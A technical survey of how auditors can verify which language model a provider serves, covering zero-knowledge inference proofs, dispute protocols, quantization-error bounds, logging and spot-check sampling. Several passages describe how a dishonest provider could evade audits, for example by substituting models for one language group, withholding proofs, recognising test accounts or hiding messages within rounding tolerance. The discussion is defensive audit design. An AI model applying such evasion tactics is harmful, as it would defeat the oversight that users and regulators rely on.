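Sable, on a different GPU, proves every step of a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds for a model with more than 50 times as many parameters. Part of the difference is that FlashProve-Next hides the weights and much of the architecture, while Sable hides nothing. But the comparison shows that checking a sample isn't enough to make floating-point proofs fast. At 450 seconds each, proving the audit's 10,000 prompts would take 1,250 GPU-hours, even for FlashProve-Next's very small model. For regular traffic, Song suggests that the provider commit to every reply but prove only about 1% of them.

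The largest model for which Song has proved a complete reply has four billion parameters, and that proof used only six draws. A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B in FP8 took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only a few blocks of weights, made those weights public, and didn't connect the result to a served reply. FlashProve hides the weights of a much larger model, but it proves an integer version of that model.

Parts of the theory are also unfinished. Song, working alone, has machine-checked many of the soundness arguments in Lean, but not the step that connects them to the program that builds the proofs. There is not yet a complete proof that the faster prover keeps the weights secret. Some newer architectures replace ordinary attention with a running summary of the text, and Song hasn't proven a floating-point bound for that operation. The contracts also need testing on chips other than Nvidia's.

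### Settling a dispute over one operation

An auditor who can rerun the model doesn't need a proof of this kind. TAO, by Yao and colleagues, accepts a provider's result unless someone challenges it, in which case it narrows the dispute to a single operation. Verde works similarly but requires both sides to get identical bits, whereas TAO allows them to use different GPUs.

The provider commits to the weights, the list of operations and an error limit for each operation. For every request, it runs the model as usual and publishes a commitment to the input and the result. Anyone with the weights can rerun the request within a set period. If a challenger's result differs from the provider's by more than the limits allow, the provider divides the computation into parts and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. The challenger picks the first part whose output is too far off, and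 the provider divides that part again. With two parts per round, a dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds to narrow down to a single operation.

By then both sides agree on the operation's inputs, so a referee has to check only that operation. Across four models, the challenger's work during the dispute was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one ordinary pass through the model.

The referee can apply two kinds of limit. The first is the statistical form of the theoretical bound, and a result outside it counts against the provider at once. If the result is inside, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the second kind, which is based on measurement. To set these measured limits, Yao and colleagues ran the same 50 inputs on four types of GPU, took the largest differences for each operation and tripled them. On Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical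 bounds.

Yao and colleagues then searched for deviations that a dishonest provider could use to change the model's prediction to a chosen alternative while staying within the limits. On Qwen3-8B, the search succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts under worst-case bounds and up to 2.4% under statistical ones. On BERT-large, it succeeded in 58.6% of attempts under worst-case bounds. Under the measured limits, it never succeeded on any of the three models tested, even when those limits were tripled. None of 1,000 honest runs led to a false dispute.

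These results also matter for FlashProve-Next, because its limits are worst-case bounds. But the success rates may not apply to it, because its bounds use tighter assumptions about the order of addition than the general formula does. Song can't simply switch to measured limits, because an honest run might exceed one on an unusual prompt, and each such failure would leak information about the hidden model. TAO can use measured limits because its weights are open and a committee can settle occasional false alarms.

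The settings TAO requires made Qwen3-8B only 0.3% slower, but the baseline also ran in FP32. A provider that normally serves BF16 or FP8 would lose more speed by switching to FP32. TAO's theoretical bounds assume rounding to the nearest value, which tensor cores don't always do. New chips or software can require new measurements.

The protection also requires someone with the weights and enough computing power to rerun a request before the deadline. Otherwise, a wrong result stands. When a case goes to the committee, the protection requires most of its members to be honest.

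Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for tokens whose scores are almost equal, such as choosing the lower-numbered token, but the provider and challenger must first agree on which scores count as almost equal. If the cut-off is a difference of 0.01, one GPU may compute 0.0099 and another 0.0101, so two honest runs can still pick different tokens.

### Exactness or tolerance

Song objects to integer proofs because the integer model is "not what runs", which can leave an honest provider without a valid proof. Solberg argues instead that the server should run the integer model, because floating-point results vary and a proof needs an exact integer function. Solberg says approximate checks of the floating-point computation "answer a different question".

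That remark is about *TOPLOC*, in which a server records short fingerprints of its internal calculations and another provider later checks them. It isn't a direct reply to Song, but it also applies to FlashProve-Next, because Song doesn't claim that two compliant runs will produce the same text.

Song's objection is decisive against a provider that proves one model and serves another. The outputs of Solberg's integer Qwen2.5-32B and the BF16 original differ so often that hardly any long reply from a BF16 server would have a valid Sable proof. If the provider serves the integer model instead, it runs the same model it proves, and the remaining objection is to that model's lower quality and speed.

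Solberg's point matters more for some audits than for others. An auditor doesn't need exact results to detect a secret switch to a cheaper model, because the errors from 4-bit weights are hundreds of times larger than those from honest rounding. But to count rare harmful replies, the auditor has to know that the provider didn't choose among several acceptable tokens. FlashProve-Next can't show this at its default thresholds, and even a version that checked every token would leave the provider some choice when the top tokens are nearly tied.

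*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* takes a third position, keeping the floating-point engine but still requiring an exact match. It warns that a dishonest operator could use the freedom that approximate checks allow to hide messages in the output or run unreported work. Because software can reproduce a GPU's rounding, an auditor could rerun the request and require the same bits. This removes the provider's choice near ties, but the auditor needs the weights and a full record of how the server ran the request.

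Without exact replay, an auditor can treat the count of harmful replies as a noisy measurement. Server load alone changed some final answers in the GSM8K tests by Xin and colleagues, so a model that gave three harmful replies to 10,000 prompts in one permitted run might give two or five in another. Repeating the audit several times would show how much the count varies between honest runs, but not how much a provider could change it by choosing among permitted runs.

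## Proving how far the integer model can drift from the original

A provider could also keep serving the floating-point model, use the integer model for the auditor's proofs, and prove that no score differs between the two by more than some amount ε. Users would lose no quality, and the auditor would know how far each finding could be off. This bound has to cover the whole network, which is much harder than bounding each operation from its own recorded inputs. Existing methods work only on networks thousands of times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B.

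### The margin rule

Suppose the integer model scores two answers 10.0 and 9.0, and ε is 0.4. The original model's score is then at least 9.6 for the first answer and at most 9.4 for the second, so both models pick the first. In the worst case, the top score falls by ε and the runner-up's rises by ε, so the top answer cannot change if the margin exceeds 2ε. If the scores were 10.0 and 9.3, the original model could score the second answer higher.

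Applying the rule requires only ε and the integer model's margin, and a proof can include a check of the margin with little extra work. Sable already looks up the top token's lead over every other token, so requiring each lead to exceed 2ε would only shift those lookups by a constant.

The rule is often stricter than necessary, because the errors in two scores can have the same sign. If rounding raises both scores by 0.3, the margin between them stays the same. A direct bound on the change in the margin can therefore be tighter than 2ε.

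### How errors grow through the layers

Suppose each layer can enlarge an incoming error by a factor of up to 1.2. Over Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers, the error could grow by a factor of up to 1.2^64, or about 117,000. An error of 0.001 at the start could become 117 at the end, far more than any realistic margin.

Every layer also adds rounding errors of its own. If a layer multiplies the incoming error by at most a and adds at most r, the error after L layers is at most

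r · (a^L − 1)/(a − 1).

With a = 1.2 and L = 64, this is about 584,000 times r. The result is very sensitive to a, the factor per layer. For example, a would have to be less than 1.037 to keep a^64 from exceeding 10.

Real errors grow much more slowly than the worst-case bound. A layer that stretches one combination of activations by 1.2 may shrink many others, and a rounding error is unlikely to line up with the most sensitive combination in every layer. A proof can use this only if it tracks how the errors in different activations are related. Most research on these bounds is about doing that efficiently.

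### Bounding the difference between two networks

The simplest method computes the range of possible outputs for each network and subtracts one range from the other. This can overestimate the drift because it doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input. Suppose quantization rounds a weight of 1.2 to 1.25, and the input lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The original product lies between 0.48 and 0.96, and the quantized one between 0.5 and 1.0. Subtracting the ranges puts the difference between −0.46 and 0.52. The actual difference is 0.05 times the input, so it lies between 0.02 and 0.04.

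Differential verification avoids this by tracking the difference itself from layer to layer. If w and x are the original weight and input, and w′ and x′ the quantized ones, then

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

The term w′(x′ − x) carries forward the error from earlier layers, and (w′ − w)x is the new error from rounding the weight. Earlier differential methods could handle rounded weights but not rounded activations. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) handled both by adding half a rounding step for each activation.

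QEBVerif calculates the difference in two ways. The interval version stores a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. The symbolic version writes these limits as linear formulas in the network's inputs, so opposite errors can cancel before it computes any numbers. If neither version proves the required bound, QEBVerif passes the problem to an exact optimization program, which can take hours.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the interval version on a 4-bit network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The method bounds the error between −0.245 and 0.118. Running all 49 permitted inputs through the original and 4-bit networks gives a largest error of 0.152 in magnitude, so after one hidden layer the bound is already 1.6 times the true maximum.

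They also tested networks that recognize handwritten digits and use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each bound had to hold for every image that could be made by changing each pixel of a given image by at most 3 brightness steps out of 255. The table gives the results for 8-bit networks. The widths are for the interval proven to contain the error in the predicted digit's score, and the last column counts how many of 150 attempts to prove a given error limit succeeded.

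| Hidden layers | Parameters | Width, separate ranges | Width, interval version | Width, symbolic version | Time, symbolic version | Limits proved, symbolic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 79,500 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.4 s | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 89,600 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 2.8 s | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 99,700 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 | 4.6 s | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 669,700 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 21 s | 128 |
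| 4 of 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 274 s | 27 |

The interval version degrades most with depth, and with four hidden layers it does no better than subtracting separate ranges. The symbolic version degrades more slowly, but even its interval is 6.2 wide on the largest network, whose accuracy was about 98% both before and after quantization. In tests that left out the largest network, the exact program raised the share of tasks solved from 60% to 89%, with up to an hour per task.

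More recent work computes the bounds faster and, in some cases, makes them tighter. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe each activation as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, an activation between 0.4 and 0.8 becomes 0.6 + 0.2u. If two activations depend on the same u, the method can detect when their errors cancel. Each neuron whose rounding or clipping is uncertain adds one new unknown.

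They compared this method with QEBVerif's symbolic version on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. For the smallest input region, their tighter variant gave intervals 1.4 wide on average in 0.09 seconds, while QEBVerif's were 8.5 wide and took 0.42 seconds. For the largest region, both methods took about 0.7 seconds and gave intervals too wide to be useful, at 706 for the new method and 435 for QEBVerif. In the second-largest region, the new method's widths changed by less than 0.3% between 6-bit and 10-bit networks, which suggests that they mostly reflected the size of the region rather than quantization.

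*SimCert* (2026) reports the same inflation of worst-case ranges in the output layer when comparing original and compressed networks. It also tracks differences layer by layer and offers probabilistic certificates as an alternative. These can be enough for ordinary inputs, but they are weaker evidence for an audit that looks for rare failures or uses deliberately unusual prompts.

Qwen2.5-32B has about 8,000 times as many parameters as QEBVerif's largest test network, and about 2.5 million times as many as the collision-avoidance networks. These methods also handle fixed weights and simple functions of one number, whereas attention multiplies activations by one another and then applies exponentials and divisions. An image's input range can be defined by making pixels slightly brighter or darker, but text has no obvious equivalent. A bound for one exact prompt needs no input range, but the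 rounding errors still grow through 64 layers. Song computed guaranteed limits for a much smaller language model, and they were useless after a single layer.

### Finding and correcting doubtful answers

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents CoMPAQt, a system that bounds the margin instead of each score. For each class c, CoMPAQt looks for the largest margin d that the quantized network has on any input it classifies as c but the original classifies differently. If the quantized network classifies an input as c with a margin above d, the original must do so too. If the optimization program stops early, its value for d may be too high but never too low, so the guarantee still holds.

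This threshold applies to every possible input, and checking it takes one comparison per answer. If the margin is below the threshold, CoMPAQt runs the input again in a more precise version of the network. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network picks that class with a margin of 2. CoMPAQt skips the 12-bit network, which would probably miss its threshold too, and tries the 16-bit one. If no quantized version clears its threshold, CoMPAQt uses the original network.

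On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the results were as follows.

| Precision | Average threshold | Test images with guaranteed agreement | Test images with actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.85 | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| 12 bits | 0.16 | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| 16 bits | 0.012 | 99.4% | 99.99% |

At 8 bits, the two networks nearly always agree, but CoMPAQt can guarantee agreement for only one image in seven. Because so many images then need a second run, starting with the 12-bit network takes less computation overall. Across all their tests, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen matched the original network's classifications on every input while reducing the computation needed for multiplication by a factor of 3.8 on average.

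They also simulated 10,000 flights in which small networks chose a manoeuvre every second for five minutes. The 8-bit networks' paths differed from the original's by an average of nearly 14 miles, and even the 16-bit networks' paths by almost a mile. With CoMPAQt's corrections, the paths were identical. Small differences compound in the same way in generated text.

In an audit, a provider could prove the integer model's answer and show that its margin clears the threshold. The finding would then also apply to the original model. If the margin fell below the threshold, the answer would need a floating-point proof, or the auditor would have to count it as unresolved. With thresholds as loose as those of the 8-bit digit classifier, most answers would fall short.

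CoMPAQt is even further from handling language models than QEBVerif is. The digit classifier has about 42,000 weights, and finding the threshold for one class took 24 to 90 minutes on 32 processor cores. A language model has a class for every token, so Qwen2.5-32B would need 152,064 thresholds. The difficulty of each search can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons times the number of bits.

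### Polynomial networks

Inference on encrypted data raises a similar problem. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read, but the common schemes for neural networks mainly support addition and multiplication, so developers replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625 is always within 0.0625 of ReLU. But at x = 10 it gives about 55 instead of 10, so one activation outside the expected range can corrupt all the computation that follows.

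*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) constructs polynomial networks with a robustness guarantee and also bounds how far they can differ from the originals. For this, it extends VeryDiff, a tool for differential verification. Suppose the polynomial stays within e of the original function, the function's slope is never steeper than s, and the inputs of the two versions differ by at most Δ. Their outputs then differ by at most

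e + sΔ.

For SiLU, the activation function in Qwen's layers, s is about 1.1, so the function can enlarge an error slightly. The weights before and after it can enlarge the error much more. Replacing a function with a polynomial therefore doesn't prevent errors from growing through the layers.

The provider could instead train the polynomial network and serve it to users. This would close the fidelity gap in the same way as serving the integer model, because there would be no separate original and so no bound to prove. Polynomials also suit proofs, since the prover already writes everything as polynomial equations.

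The provider would still have to define the network's arithmetic in integers, with rounding between steps, because raising 127 to the fifth power gives about 33 billion, far above Sable's prime. The provider would also have to keep every activation inside the range where the polynomials behave well, and show that the model's quality is acceptable. For a large language model, this would be a new training project with an uncertain result, whereas converting Qwen2.5-32B to integers takes a few minutes.

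### Rounding in the original model

Most of these bounds leave a further gap because they treat the original network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define their "floating-point network" this way, as does QEBVerif. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls exact arithmetic an idealized setting and treats verification with finite-width arithmetic as a separate problem.

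Rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its value never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit floating point it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relied on the function never falling would be wrong about the program that runs.

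A complete bound therefore needs two parts. If the integer model is within ε₁ of the exact one and the served model is within ε₂ of it, the two can differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂, so the margin has to exceed 2(ε₁ + ε₂). Unless the provider fixes the order of every sum, ε₂ has to cover all the orders its server might use. ε₂ may not be much smaller than ε₁, because BF16 also rounds coarsely and its errors grow through the layers.

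General tools for verifying software can analyze floating-point programs directly, but they aren't ready for this task. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

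### Proving a bound on hidden weights

An auditor who can't see the weights can't recompute the bound ε. The provider would have to commit to both the original and the integer weights, then prove that it computed ε correctly from them.

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a different purpose. They show that a hidden trained model lies within a certain distance of the mathematically best model for its training data, without anyone having to compute the best model. For the models they study, the distance is at most the size of the gradient (the slope of the training error at the trained weights) divided by a known constant.

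Their proof uses fixed-point interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds outwards. With three decimal places, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and doubling it gives 0.666 to 0.668. The true value always stays inside the interval, so approximation can loosen the bound but never make it false. In their experiments, the fixed-point steps loosened the bound by only about 0.001.

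Tan and colleagues tested logistic regression and support vector machines, simple models that need only one weighted sum for each prediction. A provider could use the same arithmetic to track the original language model inside a proof. But rounding outward at every step would make the bound grow even more from layer to layer, and each value would need an upper and a lower limit, so the proof would take more computation. The method allows a bound to be checked without revealing the weights, but it does not tighten the bound for a deep network.

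### Measured errors and proven bounds

Measured errors are much smaller than any error bound these methods could prove for a language model. Solberg compared the margin between the two best answers in the BF16 and integer models on every seventh MMLU question, about 2,000 in all. The integer models' errors on this margin were 1.8 to 2.3 nats (natural-log units). An error of 2 nats changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 7.

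The median margin was 8.3 nats for Qwen2.5-32B, 5.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 5.6 for Qwen3-32B. At a margin of 5.6 nats, the best answer is about 270 times as likely as the runner-up. For random errors with a typical size of 2 nats, Ferrara's formula gives an answer with a 5.6-nat margin about a 1 in 400 chance of changing, and an answer with a 2-nat margin about a 16% chance. Solberg's data are consistent with this. Compared with Qwen2.5-32B, more answers changed on both Qwen3 models, and their narrower margins explain about 85% of the increase on Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 60% on Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 figures come from an earlier calibration, so the released versions may do somewhat better.

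These numbers describe typical errors on exam questions, not the largest error on any prompt. An auditor can use them to estimate how many answers would change on similar questions, but they don't guarantee any particular answer. They also can't rule out that a provider has altered one version to behave differently on a few chosen prompts. A proven bound would rule that out wherever it applied. But to prove that the answer stays the same on even half of the MMLU questions for Qwen3-32B, the bound would have to keep the error in the margin below 5.6 nats after 64 layers.

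### Findings that would carry over

If someone did prove a small ε for a language model, the proof would help most with audits that compare a score with a threshold on fixed inputs. Suppose a model rates 10,000 posts for harmfulness, the threshold is 5, and ε is 0.3. The integer model flags 40 posts, six of which score below 5.3, and another nine posts score between 4.7 and 5. The original model might not flag those six and might flag those nine, so it must flag between 34 and 49 posts. The two models' average scores over the same posts would differ by at most 0.3.

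Both models give the same multiple-choice answer wherever the margin exceeds 2ε. The probabilities they assign to each token of a given text agree to within a factor of e^(2ε). In all these cases, both models read the same input at every step. With open weights, an auditor could run both models on the fixed inputs and compare them. The bound is more useful when the weights are hidden, or when it also covers prompts that the auditor never tried.

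Matching outputs are much harder to guarantee for long generated replies. With greedy decoding, the two models are guaranteed to produce the same reply only if the margin exceeds 2ε at every token. If 5% of positions fell short, independently of one another, only about one 200-token reply in 28,000 would meet this condition. If 0.1% fell short, about 82% of replies would. The remaining replies might still match, but the bound couldn't prove it.

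Random sampling makes the comparison one of probabilities. At a temperature of 1 and with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, the probability of any kind of reply up to n tokens long can differ between the models by a factor of at most

e^(2εn).

For 200 tokens and an ε of 0.001, the factor is about 1.5, so a true rate of 3 harmful replies in 10,000 for the integer model would mean a rate between 2 and 4.5 in 10,000 for the original. With an ε of 0.01, the factor is about 55. An auditor with only a moderately tight bound would therefore do better to ask questions with one-token answers, such as whether the model would agree to a dangerous request. But the model's answer may not match what it does when someone makes that request.

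## Tying an audit to the model in service

A proof shows what a committed model does, but the provider can still serve a different one. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call this the deployment integrity gap and compare it to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Better arithmetic alone can't close the gap. The provider also has to publish what it serves, let evaluators test exactly that, and let outsiders check that users' replies come from it.

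### From the commitment to a user's reply

The provider first commits to everything that shapes an answer, including the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Even this may leave out part of the service, because an answer can pass through several models. The first version of Song's system covers neither text from other models, such as summaries of the main model's reasoning, nor separate classifiers that screen requests. Each of these would need its own commitment. An audit of the main model alone would count harmful replies that a filter blocks before users see them, and miss any harm that a second model adds when it rewrites the answers.

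Evaluators then test the committed function with the system prompt, template and temperature that users get. In the running example, the provider answers the auditor's 10,000 prompts and proves that the committed function produced the replies, and the auditor counts three harmful ones. A binding commitment does not ensure that test results hold on new data, so the test data must be independent of the model, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues argue in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026).

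When the model goes into service, the provider labels each reply with the commitment it belongs to. The provider also adds a hash of the prompt and reply to a public log, so it can't change the reply later. Most replies never need a proof, but the provider must be able to produce one for any entry in the log. The audit applies to a reply if the proof is valid and its commitment matches the one in the audit report. Sable's verifier compares the commitments first, so it rejects a proof about the wrong model before starting the slow part of the check.

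Lycklama and colleagues found that, for some models, linking each proof to a commitment took more than 90% of the prover's time in earlier systems. Their method cut the overhead of this step from 11.5 times to 1.1 times for VGG, an image classifier.

### Two audit protocols

The audits by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use a protocol called ZKAudit, in which the provider proves both the training and the audit. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the training examples, because a provider that could choose the order could plant behaviour that appears only on particular inputs.

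One audit tests whether a recommender suppresses an item. It estimates the item's rank by comparing its score with those of randomly drawn items. To keep the error below ε, except with probability α, the audit needs

N = ln(2/α)/(2ε²)

comparisons. With α at 10%, this gives 600 comparisons for an error of five percentage points and 14,979 for one percentage point. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran both versions on a film recommender, at a cost of $0.42 and $10.59. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points, so the formula is cautious.

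Other audits cost more. Comparing every image in a training set of about 1,000 flower photographs with a copyright holder's work cost $108. An audit of how the recommender would behave with different training inputs cost $8,456, because the provider had to train the model twice and prove both runs. All these models are tiny compared with a chatbot, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of auditing one.

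ZKAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the architecture. Training in fixed-point numbers lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. An auditor of a social network would need further proofs that the posts fed into the audit are real and that the provider prepared them correctly. The audit proof also doesn't show that the app uses the committed weights. To show that, the provider would have to prove that those weights produced some of the recommendations users received.

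Scaramuzza and colleagues start from a finished model. In their example, a bank has to show that its credit scores come from an approved model without revealing the model. The bank converts the model into the equations used in the proof, then publishes a hash that covers those equations, the converted weights and the lookup tables. The regulator approves a set of test inputs, and a second hash fixes that set. Each proof shows that the hashed model gives the stated score for an approved input.

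The proof covers the converted model, and Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that conversion can introduce relative errors of up to 0.1%. On a credit score of 620, that is 0.62 points, which could change the decision for an applicant at the cut-off. They ask the bank to check that the error is too small to matter to the regulator, or to prove a separate bound on it. This is realistic for their credit model, which has about 7,800 parameters, but not yet for a large language model.

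The suggested ways to connect the audit to the live service are signed logs of the model files that servers load, hardware attestation, or a hash chain of all inputs and outputs. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so the provider can't delete or alter an old entry without detection. The chain records what the service answered but not which model produced it, so an auditor still needs proofs for some of the entries.

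### Re-checks after an update

In the bank's case, any new conversion, calibration or weight update changes the hash, and the old proofs no longer apply. Chatbot providers change their services often, and repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. A provider and its auditor could agree in advance on what each kind of change requires.

| Change | What changes in the public record | What to test again |
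|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | The weight commitment | Everything |
| Same original weights, new rounding or calibration | The hash of the constants, and possibly the weight commitment | Everything |
| New system prompt | In FlashProve-Next, a small part of the commitment; in Sable, the token sequence of each statement | Every test that included the old prompt |
| New temperature or sampling rule | The decoding settings or the sampling part of the commitment | Every test of sampled replies |
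| New type of GPU, integer model | Nothing | Nothing, if the new engine gives the same bits |
| New type of GPU, floating-point model | The recorded hardware or the rounding contract | Everything, if the audit relied on exact results |
| New commitment to the same weights | The commitment | Nothing, if the provider proves that the weights are the same |

The second row is strict because a model's outputs can change even when the developer hasn't retrained it. Solberg removed about half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's excess perplexity just by changing how the integer version divides precision between queries and keys. A change that large could also alter how often the model gives harmful replies.

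With Sable, 100 GPUs could prove the 10,000-prompt audit in under three hours. Evaluators would probably need longer than that to score the replies and investigate the bad ones, so proving would not be the main source of delay. Proving the audit every week would cost about $33,000 a year.

Some changes can't wait even a few hours. If users discover a prompt that makes the chatbot give dangerous instructions, the provider may want to change its system prompt immediately. The agreement could allow this as long as the public record lists the new version as untested until the results arrive. Users would then know which replies the old findings cover.

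### How many replies to check

If a proof costs c times as much as the reply, proving a share f of replies raises the inference bill by a fraction f · c. At 50 times the cost of inference, proving 1% of replies raises the bill by 50%. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, so proving 1% of replies with it would raise the bill by 70 to 95%.

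A large service can check a much smaller share, because the chance of catching a substitution depends on the number of checks. As with spot checks within one reply, n random checks miss a substitution that affects a share q of replies with probability

(1 − q)^n.

With q at 1%, 300 checks miss the substitution about 5% of the time, whether the service sends 100,000 replies a day or 100 million. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of catching rarer substitutions. The dollar figures assume Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token exchange. The last column assumes a million replies a day and proofs that cost 50 times as much as inference.

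| Share of replies substituted | Checks needed | Cost of proofs | Addition to one day's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $19 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $192 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $1,920 | 150% |

Random checks are therefore a cheap way to stop a provider from saving money with a smaller model. A provider that uses the smaller model for 1% of replies saves at most 1% of its bill, and with 300 checks a day, its chance of going undetected for a week is less than one in a billion. Random checks are a poor defence against a provider that changes one reply in 10,000 for a reason other than saving money.

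Random checks spread over all traffic also work badly if the provider concentrates its substitutions on a small group. Suppose 0.5% of requests are in Swahili and the provider answers all of them with a cheaper model. Then 300 checks have a 22% chance of including no Swahili request, whereas a single check reserved for Swahili would catch the substitution. Auditors should therefore divide the sample by language, type of customer and any other group that a provider might treat differently.

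The auditor must choose which requests to check after the replies are in the log and can no longer be changed. A provider that knew the choice in advance could use the audited model for only those requests. Once a reply is in the log, running the audited model helps the provider only if it produces the same text, or text within the limits the proof allows. To discourage the provider from leaving replies out of the log, users can check that theirs are there, and the auditor can send requests from ordinary customer accounts and check that the replies were logged.

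A missing proof also has to count against the provider. If a provider substitutes 1% of replies, 300 checks will include three substituted replies on average. If the auditor excuses up to three missing proofs as technical faults, a dishonest provider that withholds the proofs for those replies will pass about 65% of the time. An honest provider will have faults too, so the auditor needs a way to investigate them, such as asking for the proof again on other hardware.

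Random checks help less when the model is very small, because proving then takes far longer relative to inference. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested them on a credit-style model with 110 parameters, which takes 4.7 microseconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove. Checking 1% of inputs still made the average input take about 1,200 times as long as it would without checks. They also tried checking one input in 1,000, but their stream had only 300 inputs. At that rate, a second model's average time per input was slightly below its time without checks, presumably because no input was selected for checking.

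### What the developer has to provide

Serving the integer model changes the product most, because the developer needs new serving software and must either accept lower accuracy or pay for more training. Sable, as it stands, is also unsuitable for companies that sell access to a secret model.

A developer that lets auditors rerun requests can keep its floating-point model, but it has to record the hardware and settings used for each reply and switch to kernels that give repeatable results. The auditor also needs the weights, which for a closed model probably means working on the developer's premises or inside secure hardware.

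Song's approach changes the product least and requires the most recording. The provider has to keep the recorded activations until it has made any proof the auditor asks for. The current system also reveals the rough dimensions of the model. Because updates to the commitment are public, competitors can see when the developer changes its model, but not what changed.

All the proof-based approaches need GPUs for proving. For 3,000 checks a day on Qwen2.5-32B, Sable would need just over three GPUs running around the clock. That is a small number for a large provider, but a noticeable load for a company with only a few GPUs of its own.

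### Why a developer might agree

Developers have their own reasons to want proof of which model is running. An employee or an intruder could replace the weights or tamper with replies before they reach the user. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, names protection against insiders as an incentive for developers. It describes proving which version is in service as commercially useful and technically achievable.

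Anthropic gives the example of a routing service, a company that passes customers' requests to various developers' models. It could save money by secretly using a cheaper model, and the customer would blame the developer whose name was on the answer. Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help show compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

The developer of an open model gains if every host serves it faithfully, but the host, a different company, pays for the proofs and can no longer compress the model further without telling anyone. A host may still agree to provide proofs if its customers will pay more for verified replies, or if a large buyer requires them by contract.

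Some developers already give outsiders deeper access than a proof requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. An evaluator inside the company could compare the tested configuration with the one on the servers. The public would have to trust the evaluator's judgement and trust that its access was sufficient, but the developer wouldn't have to change the model's arithmetic.

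### If the developer refuses

None of these protocols can force a developer to take part. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a provider to decline some audits, such as one that outputs the training data.

If the weights are open, an auditor can test the model without anyone's permission and then send the same prompts to companies that host it. Large differences between the outputs suggest that a host has changed the model or its settings, while small ones could come from rounding or server load.

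With a closed model, the auditor can only send prompts through ordinary accounts and study the replies. This can reveal big changes. Suppose the developer reported three harmful replies to 10,000 prompts, and the auditor finds 12 when it sends 10,000 similar prompts to the public service. If both versions had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. But the auditor can't tell from this result what changed, and the developer might recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. Song points out that an auditor who sees only the text of replies can't catch a provider that rarely substitutes another model.

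If a developer refuses to supply a proof, the auditor can still report exactly what it tested, when, and through which service, without claiming that the findings cover anything else. A buyer or regulator can then decide whether that is enough. A developer will find it harder to refuse if its competitors supply proofs or if buyers start to treat an unverified model as a risk.

### Hardware attestation

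A provider can also use hardware to show which model it is serving, without proving any arithmetic. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into the chip. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An outsider who trusts the maker's key can compare the list with published values and confirm that the machine loaded the expected program and weights.

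The model runs in its native BF16 or FP8, so users get the same quality as before. If evaluators test the same software and weights, the audit and the service use the same model. But attestation doesn't make the results repeatable, because a server can pass every check and still give different replies to the same prompt as its load changes. If the auditor wants one exact function, the provider would also need batch-invariant kernels.

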